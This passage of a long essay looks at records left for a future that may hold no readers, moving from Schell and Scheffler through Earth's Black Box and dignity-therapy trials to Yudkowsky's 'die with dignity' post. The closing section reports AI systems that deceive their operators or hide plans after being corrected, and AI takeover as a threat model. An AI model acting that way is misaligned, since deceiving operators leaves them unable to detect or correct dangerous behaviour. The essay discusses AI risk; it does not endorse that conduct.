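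Schell concluded that the duty to remember moves to the people alive before the extinction, who must bear witness and judge the crime in advance because nobody will be able to do so afterwards. This stirring conclusion stretches the idea of bearing witness. A witness reports what she has seen, and nobody can have seen the extinction of humanity, though people can bear witness to the arsenals, the war plans and the accidents. Schell was mostly describing a duty to warn, which gives a record a different purpose from Lichtenstein's.

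Schell also anticipated that people would avoid the problem by imagining an alien or a god looking down on the ruins. He said they had "covertly manufactured a survivor". But he thought it "barely conceivable" that some new intelligent animal might study what was left. He also pointed out that scientists often make the same discovery independently, whereas no two poets are known to have independently written the same poem. This suggests that a later species could work out nuclear physics for itself but would need a record to learn that a girl of twenty months in the Warsaw Ghetto spoke perfect Yiddish.

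The book is weakest on how the threat affected people living under it. Schell thought the danger of extinction was already damaging love, marriage, politics and art. He suggested, for example, that artists had turned to "happenings", which leave no finished object, partly because they could no longer count on a future audience. He conceded that nobody could prove any of this. Artists also had other reasons to experiment, and people in 1982 still married and wrote books.

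### Scheffler's two thought experiments

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler approached the subject without reference to nuclear weapons. In *The Afterlife*, lectures he gave at Berkeley in March 2012, he asked what people would stop caring about if they knew that no one would come after them. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death, not life in heaven. He published the lectures with replies from other philosophers as *Death and the Afterlife* in 2013.

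In Scheffler's first scenario, a person knows she will live to a normal age, but that the earth and everyone on it will be destroyed thirty days after she dies. He expects her to lose interest in many of her projects, although the disaster will not shorten her life.

Grief could explain some of this reaction, since the disaster would also kill any friends and children who outlived her. Scheffler's second scenario removes that explanation. He took it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which human beings have become infertile, nearly the same case as Schell's sterilising substance. Everyone alive can live out a full life, but nobody replaces them. James imagined that people would sink into apathy, with symptoms including "a perpetual disabling headache" (her list is reproduced in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare).

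Scheffler conjectured from these cases that people would lose much of their attachment to many activities if they no longer believed that humanity would continue. He called this the afterlife conjecture. The activities listed in Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* fall roughly into three groups.

The clearest cases are projects that will probably pay off only after the people working on them die. A cancer researcher can accept that she may not see a cure, as long as somebody will. Efforts to maintain or reform something meant to last, such as an institution, a city's infrastructure or the natural environment, come next, along with having children. Scheffler was less certain about the last group, which includes art, music, literature, philosophy and history, and possibly even the pleasures of food, drink and sex.

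Ringelblum's archive has features of all three. Its benefits would come after the war, it continued a tradition of collecting that went back to Dubnow, and it was a work of history. On Scheffler's view, it should have been among the first projects to lose their point if its makers had expected nobody anywhere to survive.

Scheffler also drew a more surprising conclusion about selfishness, that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. Everybody now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and knowing this does not stop people from working or falling in love. In the infertility scenario they die no sooner, and the only change is that strangers who would have been born are not. Scheffler's conclusion follows if this change would demoralise people when their own mortality does not. Without the expectation that others will live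 after us, he says in a passage quoted by NYU Law (2012), our sense of importance "is destabilized and begins to erode".

All this depends on a guess about how people would behave, and the main evidence for it is that a novelist found it plausible and many readers agree. The Warsaw Ghetto shows that some people can keep working when almost everyone they know is dead, but it isn't a test of the guess, because its writers believed that people would later read their work.

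### Wolf, Frankfurt and Shiffrin

Three of the philosophers who replied in the book doubted, for different reasons, that the loss would be as complete as Scheffler suggested.

Susan Wolf took up Scheffler's discussion of a scene from *Annie Hall* in which a boy named Alvy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The audience laughs because the end is so far away. But humanity will certainly die out at some point, so if Alvy is unreasonable, people who give up because they face an earlier end may be unreasonable too. Wolf also thought that the last generation would go on caring about each other, and that comforting their neighbours would give them a reason to play music or tell stories.

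The time left before the catastrophe does matter to an archivist, however, because people need to survive only long enough to find, read and use a record. For the Ringelblum Archive, this took between four years and eight decades. Alvy's distant catastrophe leaves enough time for that, but the thirty days in Scheffler's scenario are too short.

Harry Frankfurt emphasised that people value some things for their own sake. Friendship and listening to music do not become worthless because nobody will be around in a hundred years. The same is true of only some of the work that goes into an archive. Abraham Lewin's daily effort to understand what was happening could have had some value for him even with no later reader. Hersh Wasser's catalogue, the second and third copies of each document, and the tin boxes would have had very little, because they existed only so that somebody else could use the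 papers.

In her reply, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", Seana Shiffrin mainly asks whether people want the particular things they love to last, or want there to be people who go on loving something, even if they love different things. She also thought people would find it harder to accept an ending caused by a senseless accident than one that served some good purpose. Ringelblum cared about both kinds of preservation, since he wanted readers to value Yiddish culture but left them to decide what was important in the files.

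### All of its point, or only part?

The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a different worry in his review for Boston Review. He compared this dependence on later generations to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's profit comes from the next investor's money. If the value of one generation's activities depends on the value of the next generation's, then the last generation's activities would be worthless, which would make the previous generation's worthless too, and so on back to the present. Since humanity will end some day, it would follow that nothing was ever worth doing.

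Some simple arithmetic shows when the collapse follows. Let *V* be the value of one generation's activities. Suppose that an amount *a* of it does not depend on successors, and that the generation also gains a fraction *b* of the value of the next generation's activities:

*V* = *a* + *b* × (the next generation's *V*)

If *a* is zero, the value is zero for the last generation and every earlier one. If instead *a* is 60 and *b* is 0.4, both invented numbers, the last generation has a value of 60. The one before it has 60 + 0.4 × 60, or 84, the one before that has 93.6, and earlier ones approach 100. The last generation therefore has 40 per cent less value than a very early one because it has no successors, while people ten generations earlier lose almost nothing.

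So Johnston's collapse happens only if all value derives from the future. If Frankfurt is right that some activities are worthwhile in themselves, *a* is above zero. Scheffler's conjecture also allows *a* to be above zero, since he claims only that many activities would lose much of their value.

Other philosophers have argued that the loss might be smaller still. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, contends that value and meaning might robustly survive in both scenarios. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) distinguishes how people would react from how they should. A project that loses its point makes a life less valuable only if nothing equally worthwhile can replace it. So someone with enough other meaningful projects could have as good a life as before and still have reason to be sad that no one will come after them.

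This helps the person more than the archive. A historian in the last generation could take up music and live well, but that would be a reason to stop keeping records. To justify carrying on, she would need to find something in the work itself, such as the wish to see events accurately or the company of her colleagues. Record-keeping therefore loses its usual purpose of preserving information for later readers, but it does not lose all of its point. Critics later made a stronger claim about AI, that dignity itself would vanish along with human minds. This does not follow from Scheffler's argument, which concerns what people have reason to do while they are alive.

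### Plenty Coups and readers who no longer understand

People sometimes survive a catastrophe but can no longer live as they did. This case lies between an ordinary death and extinction, and the philosopher Jonathan Lear examined it in *Radical Hope* (2006), a study of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a Native American people of the northern plains.

In the late 1920s Plenty Coups told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer and former trapper. He would not say much about the years after the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved onto a reservation. He said that the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened." Yet in those years he farmed, travelled to Washington and argued for Crow land, so Lear looked for a way the remark could be true.

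His answer starts with the coup-stick. A Crow warrior who planted his stick in the ground during a battle was declaring that he would not retreat beyond it. After the US government stopped the tribes from fighting each other, a man could still plant a stick in the ground, but the act no longer meant this because there were no battles to retreat from. Lear thinks nearly everything the Crow counted as an achievement lost its meaning in the same way. He offers this as one thing Plenty Coups might have meant. Plenty Coups may also simply have been an old man describing despair.

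Lear found an answer to this kind of loss in Plenty Coups. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that a storm blew down every tree in a forest except one, the home of a chickadee. The Crow admired the chickadee for listening and learning from others, and the elders took the dream as advice to learn from the whites in order to keep their land. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, the hope that something good will come even though the person hoping does not yet have the ideas to describe it.

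A record may need more than surviving readers. Anyone can read what Plenty Coups said about coup-sticks in the life story Linderman published in 1930, but the book can't restore the practice, and no reader can now earn honour by planting one. Oyneg Shabes faced a smaller version of this problem. Few people in postwar Poland could read its Yiddish papers, and a list of doorbell codes means little to someone who doesn't know how many families shared a flat. The group's long essays on ordinary life therefore helped later readers more than a collection of objects alone could have.

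### The plaque for Okjökull

In the twenty-first century, people worried about climate change began to make records for an uncertain future. DIIS's *Today’s debates on climate and species extinction can take inspiration* links them to Schell, who had already described nuclear war as an ecological danger.

Okjökull was a small glacier on top of a volcano in western Iceland. In 2014 the glaciologist Oddur Sigurðsson concluded that it had become too thin to move under its own weight, so it no longer counted as a glacier. Cymene Howe and Dominic Boyer, anthropologists from Rice University, made a film about it and then organised a memorial. In August 2019 about a hundred people climbed the mountain and fixed a metal plaque to a rock.

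The Icelandic writer Andri Snær Magnason wrote the text, which is in Icelandic and English and is titled "A letter to the future". He predicts that all of Iceland's glaciers will go the same way within 200 years. He writes that people in 2019 know what is happening and what needs to be done, and adds, "Only you know if we did it." Below this are the date and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, 415 parts per million.

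The plaque is written for a reader in 2219 who will know how things turned out. That message would make no sense if nobody survived. But the first readers were the people who carried the plaque up the mountain and those who saw it in the news. For them, the sentence about knowing what needs to be done is an accusation, whether or not anyone reads it later. The plaque also needs no electricity, and a person who knows either language can read it in under a minute.

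### Earth's Black Box

Earth's Black Box is a much larger project for a bleaker future. The advertising agency Clemenger BBDO, an artists' collective called the Glue Society and others announced it in 2021, at the time of the COP26 climate talks in Glasgow. They named it after the flight recorders that investigators use to explain air crashes. They planned to put it on the remote west coast of Tasmania, which they chose for its geological and political stability.

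ABC's *Earth is getting a black box to record our climate change actions* described the original design, a steel container 10 metres long with walls 7.5 centimetres thick. Solar panels would power banks of hard drives. The drives would store measurements such as temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, species loss and military spending. They would also store headlines, social media posts and news from climate conferences to show how people responded.

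The makers expected to start building in the middle of 2022. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *A Monolith Designed to Record Civilization’s Downfall Is Finally Taking Shape* described a planned structure 16 metres long and 4 metres high, which the non-profit Rouser Lab would install beside a remote airfield in December. NDTV's *All About Plans To Build Earth's 'Black Box'* said that construction had begun. But on 9 July Paddison (2026), in *An impenetrable steel ‘Black Box’ will record ‘every step’ humanity takes*, reported that it had not, although people were assembling the components. Both accounts may describe the same workshop assembly. Nearly five years after the announcement, there was no box on the site. Rob Beamish, Rouser Lab's founder, blamed the delay on engineering, building approvals and above all funding, most of which has come from donors.

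The recording did exist from the start. According to ABC, hard drives began saving material during the Glasgow talks in November 2021. The developers thought the drives could hold 30 to 50 years of data, so they would be full between about 2051 and 2071. The developers were looking into steel plates for longer storage.

Ensuring that a finder could read the record is harder. In 2021 the developers admitted that the box would be useless unless someone or something found it and could interpret basic symbols. They assumed that anyone able to cut through the steel could do this. That is doubtful, because someone with the tools to cut steel may not have a machine that can read a hard drive or know how the data was stored. The developers considered including a reader activated by sunlight. By comparison, some words of Marcel Nadjari's buried letter were still legible to the naked eye.

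The project's makers have also wavered about who will read the record, speaking both of "whoever's left" after a collapse and of future civilisations after humanity has gone. Survivors, like Lear's Crow, could learn from the record if they could still understand it. If no humans are left, the box depends on the unlikely new animal that Schell mentioned. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist quoted by Paddison, suggested more modestly that the box could help to check the climate history preserved in tree rings, ice cores and corals, and to date it more precisely.

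Its makers also want it to influence people now. Jonathan Kneebone of the Glue Society told ABC that people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. But journalists and archives have long recorded politicians. Beamish relies more on fear, which he calls "a massive motivator for climate action". Hayhoe disagrees, saying that frightened people who don't know what to do will do nothing. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies climate communication at Yale, said that fear suits an immediate threat better than a problem that worsens over decades. He also said that the box would need years of repeated coverage to stay in people's minds.

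The box has not been built, but its announcement in 2021 made headlines around the world and prompted a joke on American late-night television. If the project is meant as a warning, that publicity has already achieved much of its purpose. The project has achieved almost nothing as a record for posterity, because the data is still not stored in anything built to last.

### Which uses need a later reader

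The four uses of a record depend on readers in different ways, and on how humanity ends. A last generation without children would still have decades to read, hold trials and remember, while a sudden extinction would leave no time for any of this.

| Use of the record | People survive, but their way of life ends | No more births | Everyone dies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Can work if it arrives in time | Too late to prevent the ending, unless someone finds a cure | Works only beforehand |
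| Evidence in court | Possible, though perhaps under other people's laws | Possible for some decades | Impossible |
| Posterity | Possible if readers still understand it | Only the last generation can read it | Impossible |
| Effect on the maker | Possible | Possible, though the maker may lose heart | Possible until the end |

A record made as evidence or for posterity serves its purpose only if someone reads it later. A warning is meant for people who are alive now and able to act, so the prospect of extinction makes it more urgent. Only the effect on the person making the record doesn't depend on anyone reading it.

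Even the comfort of making a record may depend on believing that someone will read it. David Graber's peace of mind came from hiding the papers for people who would dig them up. If he had thought nobody would, he might still have valued the company of the two men with him in the cellar and the chance to defy the Germans, but it is hard to see why he would have packed the boxes.

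## Since 2005: trials of what leaving a record does for its maker

David Graber wrote that he could die in peace after helping to bury the archive, but nobody can know how he would have felt without it. Researchers can make that comparison with hospital patients by asking some dying people to leave a record and giving others a different kind of care. Most of these trials study dignity therapy, a short treatment created by Harvey Chochinov, a psychiatrist in Winnipeg, Canada. In it, a dying patient makes an edited record of their life for those left behind. The trials use "dignity" to mean patients' sense of their own worth, as reported on questionnaires, which is narrower than what philosophers mean by the word.

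### How dignity therapy works

A therapist shows the patient a list of questions at a first meeting of about half an hour. The questions cover when the patient felt most alive, which roles and achievements mattered most, what the family should know or remember, and what the patient still needs to say to them. They also cover the patient's hopes for loved ones, and advice or instructions that might help them prepare for the future. The last question is whether anything else belongs in "this permanent record". Patients choose which questions to answer.

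A few days later the therapist records an interview of about an hour. A typist transcribes it word for word, and an editor turns the transcript into a clear narrative. Within about four working days the therapist reads the text aloud to the patient, who can correct mistakes and fill gaps. The patient then gets the final version to give to anyone they like. Chochinov's team calls it a "generativity document". Generativity is the wish to guide the next generation. In theory, dying people take comfort in leaving something that will outlast them.

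Oyneg Shabes also turned interview notes into fuller texts, but Ringelblum wanted the whole truth, while this document is meant to please the person it describes. On a few occasions, relatives complained that it gave a distorted picture of the patient, or that the patient had been too ill to answer properly.

### The first study, without a comparison group

*Dignity Therapy* (Chochinov, Hack and colleagues, 2005) reported on 100 terminally ill patients in Winnipeg and in Perth, Australia. After the therapy, 91 per cent said they were satisfied with it, 76 per cent reported a greater sense of dignity and 47 per cent reported a stronger will to live. Scores for suffering and depression improved slightly. Patients who thought the therapy had helped their families also tended to find life more meaningful, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

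These figures are encouraging, but every patient had the therapy. Some might have felt better after a week of kind attention from anybody, and some may have reported benefits to please the people who had visited them.

### The three-arm trial of 2011

Chochinov's team then ran a much larger trial in Canada, the United States and Australia. They published it in 2011, and a psychiatric journal reprinted it as *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2013). They randomly assigned 441 patients, all with a life expectancy of six months or less, to three groups. One group of 165 had dignity therapy, and another of 140 had standard palliative care, which included access to social workers, chaplains and psychologists.

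The remaining 136 had "client-centred care", in which a nurse talked with them about their illness and symptoms. They had as many meetings as the patients in dignity therapy, of about the same length. If a patient brought up the meaning of their life or what they would leave behind, the nurse asked no further questions about it and let the conversation return to the illness. These patients received no record of the conversations.

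The primary outcomes were changes in distress, including depression, anxiety, hopelessness, desire for death and loss of dignity. 326 patients finished (108, 111 and 107 in the three groups), and almost all the others had died or become too ill. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the distress measures.

A survey at the end produced different results. Patients rated statements about their treatment from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the averages were as follows.

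| The treatment... | Dignity therapy | Standard care | Client-centred care |
|---|---|---|---|
| has been helpful to me | 4.23 | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| has helped or will help my family | 3.93 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| has changed or could change how my family sees me | 3.58 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| has increased my sense of dignity | 3.52 | 3.09 | 3.11 |
| has increased my will to live | 2.94 | 2.76 | 2.92 |

On the first four statements, dignity therapy did significantly better than both alternatives. Some of the widest gaps were on the two statements about the family, and these were wider than the gap on the patient's own dignity. The last row shows why the 2005 study needed a comparison group. Nearly half of the patients in that study reported a stronger will to live, but in 2011 dignity therapy scored almost the same on this as talking to a nurse about symptoms.

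### Why patients praised a treatment that did not reduce their distress

The researchers' explanation is that most patients had little distress to begin with. One questionnaire listed 25 problems and asked patients to rate each from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (overwhelming). Before treatment, the dignity therapy group's average rating for "feeling life no longer has meaning or purpose" was 1.58. Their highest average for any problem was 2.47, for being unable to continue their usual routines. A patient who starts at 1 can't improve on that item, however good the treatment is, which statisticians call a floor effect.

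The two sets of questions also measured different things. The distress scales covered how patients felt before and after the treatment, while the survey covered what they thought it had done. A woman can be as sad about dying as she was last week and still be glad that her children will have the document. One patient, aged 56, said the therapy "really helped me remember who I am", an effect that none of the distress scales quite measured.

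Patients may also have given high ratings out of politeness. They knew which treatment they had received, and those in standard care had been given nothing new to praise. The researchers had staff whom the patients had never met give the final questionnaires, which reduced this risk but could not remove it. Politeness seems unlikely to explain everything, because patients in client-centred care also had a sympathetic visitor and rated the experience lower.

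The floor effect is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they accepted that nobody had yet shown dignity therapy to relieve outright distress. A later trial, *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing*, partly tested this explanation by admitting only patients who were already distressed. It randomised 68 people to dignity therapy, a version that included family caregivers, or standard care. Distress stayed level in the two therapy groups combined and rose in the standard care group. The therapy may therefore have stopped patients from getting worse, but their distress did not fall even though they had room to improve.

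### Does the document itself make a difference?

The 2011 trial could not answer this, because the comparison conversations covered a different subject and also produced no document. Vuksanovic, Green and colleagues (2017) separated these two differences in *Dignity Therapy and Life Review for Palliative Care Patients*. They randomised 70 patients in Australia to dignity therapy, to "life review", or to a waiting list followed by dignity therapy. Life review followed the same protocol as dignity therapy but produced no document.

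Only the patients who had dignity therapy straight away showed a significant rise in generativity and in "ego-integrity", which means looking back on one's life with acceptance and a sense of meaning. Dignity-related distress and physical, social and emotional well-being did not change significantly in any group. Patients were highly satisfied with the interviews, with or without a document.

This is the most direct evidence that leaving a record does something for its maker beyond the pleasure of talking about one's life, but it is thin. Only 56 patients finished, fewer than twenty per group on average. According to the trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Dignity Therapy and Life Review for Inpatients and Outpatients with Advanced Cancer* (2011), everyone knew which treatment each patient was getting, and the researchers had developed the generativity questionnaire for this study. It asked partly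 about leaving a lasting legacy, so patients who had just received a legacy document might be expected to score higher. The most troubling result is that the waiting-list patients did not improve significantly on the main measures when they later had dignity therapy, although they made documents too.

### Larger trials and reviews, 2024 to 2026

Wilkie, Fitchett and colleagues (2024), in *Engaging Mortality*, studied 579 cancer patients aged 55 or over at six American clinics. All the clinics began with usual care and switched to dignity therapy in a random order, about a year apart. The main outcome was the score on a seven-item dignity scale running from 7 to 35. The average score rose from 24.3 to 26.2 with dignity therapy, and from 25.9 to 26.3 with usual care. After adjusting for patients' starting scores, the researchers estimated a benefit of 1.8 points, which is modest.

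Wilkie and colleagues call theirs the first large trial to find a benefit on its primary outcome, and its large sample is a strength. But both groups ended at almost the same score, and the therapy group had started lower. In the trial's last year, during the COVID-19 pandemic, all the clinics were giving dignity therapy, so the statistical adjustment has to separate the therapy's effect from the pandemic's. The choice of scale may also have contributed to the result, since an earlier analysis of a large dignity therapy trial had shown that scores on this scale responded to the treatment. Dignity therapy did not significantly improve patients' preparation for death, their sense of having completed their lives, or their peaceful awareness of being terminally ill. Usual care included neither a life interview nor a document, so the trial can't show which of them mattered.

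Reviewers have found the same uneven pattern across many smaller studies. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Dignity Therapy in Patients with Advanced Cancer Receiving Palliative Care*, registered in 2025, calls the results in cancer care variable. *Evaluating the impact of early dignity therapy on quality of life*, a pilot study with brain tumour patients, says earlier research found high satisfaction but mixed effects on quality of life and on spiritual and psychosocial well-being. Harahap, Renidayati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of selected existential therapies for death anxiety*, grouped dignity therapy with three other treatments, including one based on reminiscence. Pooling these treatments may show whether they ease the fear of death, but it can't isolate the effect of leaving a document. Velasco Yanez and Laranjeira have planned a trial with 96 hospitalised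 cancer patients, which they describe as the first controlled study in Latin America.

### Testimony therapy after political violence

Dying patients mostly talk about lives they are proud of. In testimony therapy, survivors give a formal account of what others did to them, which is closer to what the Warsaw archive's witnesses did. The therapy grew out of work with former political prisoners in Chile. *Testimony Therapy* describes a version for refugees in the Netherlands, in which a patient tells their life story, including the traumatic parts, over twelve sessions. The resulting document can be read to family and friends or sent to a historical archive, so it may serve as both treatment and a record for posterity.

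In the 1990s the psychiatrist Stevan Weine and his colleagues tried testimony psychotherapy with 20 Bosnian refugees in Chicago who had survived ethnic cleansing and had post-traumatic stress disorder. According to Psychiatric News' *Psychotherapy Draws Upon Trauma Survivors' Testimonies*, the therapist learned the political history of the region beforehand, partly to help ensure the account was truthful. Symptoms fell after treatment and had fallen further six months later, but the study had no comparison group, and refugees may recover as they settle into a new country. The team's own paper, *Impact of Testimony Psychotherapy on PTSD and Depression*, suggests several possible reasons for the improvement, including the relationship with a listener and the ritual of testifying. The study could not separate these from the effect of having a document.

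In India, workers from a human rights organisation wrote down the testimonies of 23 victims over two sessions and delivered the finished texts at a ceremony in a third. Two to three months later, nearly all the victims reported greater well-being. But activists and community workers were the ones asking, which raises the same difficulty as the Aleynhilf's interviews with the people it fed. A randomised trial in Sri Lanka, with only 26 participants, found that testimony therapy improved psychosocial functioning.

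The Cambodian trial was larger, with 88 survivors of the Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979. The Center for Victims of Torture reports that its researcher Jennifer Esala and Sopheap Taing, of a Cambodian mental health organisation, assessed the therapy. Monks chanted over the testimonies in a public ceremony. Medical Xpress' *Treatment strategy provides mental health benefits to war trauma survivors* (2017) quotes a participant who compared it to "taking the thorn out from our heart" and said it let people feel forgiveness towards the perpetrators. Zalman Gradowski, by contrast, had asked his reader for revenge. Because the trial tested testimony and ceremony together, it can't show whether survivors would have gained as much from the ceremony alone, or from telling their stories with nobody writing them down.

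Testifying can also do harm. *Corrective Political Experiences*, a study of torture survivors who speak in public, notes concerns that tribunals in the country where the torture happened may set off traumatic reactions. A therapist can slow down or stop when a survivor becomes distressed, but a court questioning a witness has priorities other than the witness's wellbeing.

### Narrative exposure therapy

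Narrative exposure therapy combines the written testimony with a standard treatment for trauma, in which patients go back over frightening memories in detail until they cause less fear. The patient tells their life story in order from birth, staying with each terrible event long enough to describe what they saw, felt and thought. The therapist writes this down between sessions and reads it back at the next one for the patient to correct and extend. At the end the patient receives the whole biography.

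In 2004 Frank Neuner and colleagues reported a trial with 43 Sudanese refugees in a settlement in Uganda. They compared four sessions of narrative exposure with four of supportive counselling and with a single session of education about trauma. A year later, 29 per cent of the narrative exposure group still had post-traumatic stress disorder, against about 80 per cent in each of the other groups. This is a far larger difference than any dignity therapy trial has found, though the groups were small. It is probably weak evidence for the value of making a document, because the patients in the other two groups had neither made one nor gone through their memories in detail, and the theory behind the treatment is that going through the memories is what helps.

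### Readers who would live

None of these trials enrolled people who expected their whole community to die, so they offer limited evidence about the Warsaw Ghetto or human extinction. Survivors giving testimony had already lived through the worst. The patients in the 2011 trial were close to death, and about two-thirds had died by the time it ended, but they could choose someone to receive the document and expect that person to outlive them.

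The therapy's questions are based on this assumption. Chaim Herman and Marcel Nadjari, who wrote from Auschwitz to family and friends, could have answered most of them. Israel Lichtenstein could have described his achievements and the things he wanted remembered. A question about his hopes for his daughter's future would have been cruel, since he expected her to die with him.

The trials also left out the people in the worst condition, an omission Primo Levi described in testimony from the camps. In 2011, 42 per cent of the patients assessed were ineligible, mainly because they were too ill.

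The patients' answers suggest that much of the benefit came from believing they had done something for their families, so it may be smaller without a reader. People writing for strangers, as most of Oyneg Shabes did, could hold a similar belief, though no trial has tested this. For someone who expected no readers at all, the nearest comparison is the 2017 life review group, who told their stories to a therapist and left no record. They were glad to have done it but did not feel more strongly that they had passed something on.

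## 2021 to 2022: “dying with dignity” in AI safety

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people who expected AI to kill everyone should try to help humanity "die with dignity". Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He meant that people should keep improving humanity's odds of survival even when survival looks very unlikely.

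David Graber and Israel Lichtenstein expected to die but wrote for people who would outlive them. Yudkowsky was addressing people who expected no survivors, so his readers had to decide what was still worth doing if no one came after them.

### Why he expected everyone to die

Yudkowsky thought that companies would build AI systems far more capable than people before anyone knew how to make the systems care about human survival, and that a system that did not care could easily take over and kill everyone. He also thought that people had to get this right on the first attempt that counted, because failure would leave nobody to try again. If one company held back, he expected another to go ahead.

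In June 2022, Yudkowsky set out in *AGI ruin* his reasons for pessimism about alignment, the task of building AI that reliably pursues what people intend. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. In MIRI's copy of the list, *AGI Ruin*, he does not claim that alignment is impossible. He allows that people might manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expected them to have neither.

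A colleague at MIRI pointed out that most people working full-time on alignment thought the danger was much smaller than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky's advice was for people who shared his pessimism, and readers can judge it without deciding whether he was right about AI.

### The phrase in MIRI's conversations

In November 2021 MIRI began publishing long written conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. In one from early September, most of the other participants are anonymous (MIRI, 2021). One participant asked Yudkowsky what he would have people work on if he could direct them. He replied that he did not know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that made the problem easier than he expected, and that preparing for one probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The phrase had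 a practical purpose from the start, because people who had done good work on the mainline, the course of events he thought most likely, would be better placed to use a miracle if one came.

In later conversations, Yudkowsky mostly used the phrase to grade how foolishly people would behave before the disaster. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a collection of quotations, includes his description of an AI that openly plots against its operators and then stops. He expected the operators to conclude that their latest fix had worked, when the system had only learned to hide its plans.

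He then ranked some failures in testing an AI. Careful researchers keep some test situations out of an AI's training so they can check whether its good behaviour carries over to something new. It would be undignified to train on those situations too, because passing the test would then prove little. It would be worse to see the AI fail the test and continue anyway, and worse still never to have thought of setting a test aside.

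The last conversation, with researcher Rohin Shah, came out in March 2022 as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. In it, Yudkowsky offered to describe either a scenario in which people die with "an unrealistic amount of dignity" or a realistic one in which they die much faster. A month later, he presented dying with dignity as advice.

### Which parts were a joke?

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, under a title announcing that MIRI had a new "Death With Dignity" strategy. In much of it, he answers imaginary questioners. Near the end, he says he wants to give people who might panic an easy way to retreat. The last questioner then asks whether the whole thing is an April Fools' joke, and he replies, "Why, of course!" Relieved, the questioner asks how to choose which version of the world to believe in, and Yudkowsky answers that you choose by working out what is true.

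Some readers could not tell how much of it he meant. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had read and endorsed. Bensinger said that only the title and the answer to that last questioner were jokes, and that the title was absurd because thinking doom is likely is not a strategy. He said the rest gave Yudkowsky's real views, although Yudkowsky was speaking loosely when he put the chance of survival at 0 per cent. Bensinger also denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, that it would require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, or that it would refuse to become more hopeful if the situation improved.

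Bensinger confirmed that the largest group among MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on decisions, thought humanity's chances very low. But he rejected the idea that every researcher there put the chance of success below 5 per cent. In a survey he had run a year earlier, MIRI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent, so three of them saw at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. Only those five had replied, and Bensinger warned that they might be more or less gloomy than their colleagues.

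In 2014 Soares reportedly gave a 5 per cent chance that people would build adequate safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10 per cent after a conference in Puerto Rico, because its spirit of cooperation impressed him, and fell again when the politics got worse. These changes count in his favour, because people who believe in doom because it excuses them tend to keep the belief whatever happens.

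Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did because Yudkowsky and Soares had become gloomier and less sure which actions would help most, and had come to think survival was more likely if people talked candidly about the danger. MIRI began talking about it much more candidly in 2023.

### A better look on the tombstone

Yudkowsky used "dignity" in two senses. One concerns how humanity's last years would look. In one scenario he imagined, the work of Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of AI systems, lets someone at an AI company detect that a system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers go ahead anyway, because they can't be certain, their rivals are close behind, and nobody knows how to build a safe version. Everyone dies, but Yudkowsky thought this would be "a better look on our tombstone" than having no warning. Even a serious attempt to produce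 a warning that failed because of some technical detail would look better than no attempt. He added that people could feel slightly prouder of belonging to a species in which somebody had seen the danger.

Dying with dignity is an idea about the record humanity leaves, but Yudkowsky expected no one to be left to read the tombstone. Jonathan Schell had noticed that people who thought about nuclear extinction also secretly imagined a survivor looking at the ruins. The image still makes some sense as a way of talking to the living, just as the first people to read the plaque at Okjökull were those who carried it up. Someone deciding how to spend next year can ask how the choice would look afterwards.

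Yudkowsky judged MIRI's own history in this way too. He wrote that it would have been much sadder to face the end wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough. He was partly describing a regret he had avoided, but he also had a practical reason, since nobody could know the problem was too hard until somebody had tried to solve it.

Yudkowsky also defines dignity formally, measuring it in units of humanity's log-odds of survival. In this sense, an action has dignity only to the extent that it makes survival more likely.

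An action can add dignity in one of the two senses without adding it in the other. A full and truthful archive of how AI companies ignored the warnings, sealed in a bunker, would improve the tombstone without helping anyone to survive. If an engineer quietly fixed a dangerous flaw and told nobody, the odds of survival would improve, but there would be no record of it to put on the tombstone. The warning that the managers ignore counts under the formal definition only because there was some chance beforehand that they would listen.

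Yudkowsky wrote that, with luck, enough dignity might mean not dying at all. If he was wrong about something basic and the problem turned out to be easier, people who had understood the danger and built up skills could take advantage of that. He immediately told his readers not to count on such luck, because surprises in a difficult technical field usually make matters worse.

### Counting dignity in bits

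The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it does not. If *p* is the chance of survival, then

log-odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one "bit". A 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 1, or zero bits. One more bit makes the odds 2 to 1, a chance of about 67 per cent. A 0.1 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 999, and one more bit makes them 2 to 999, or just under 0.2 per cent.

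| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
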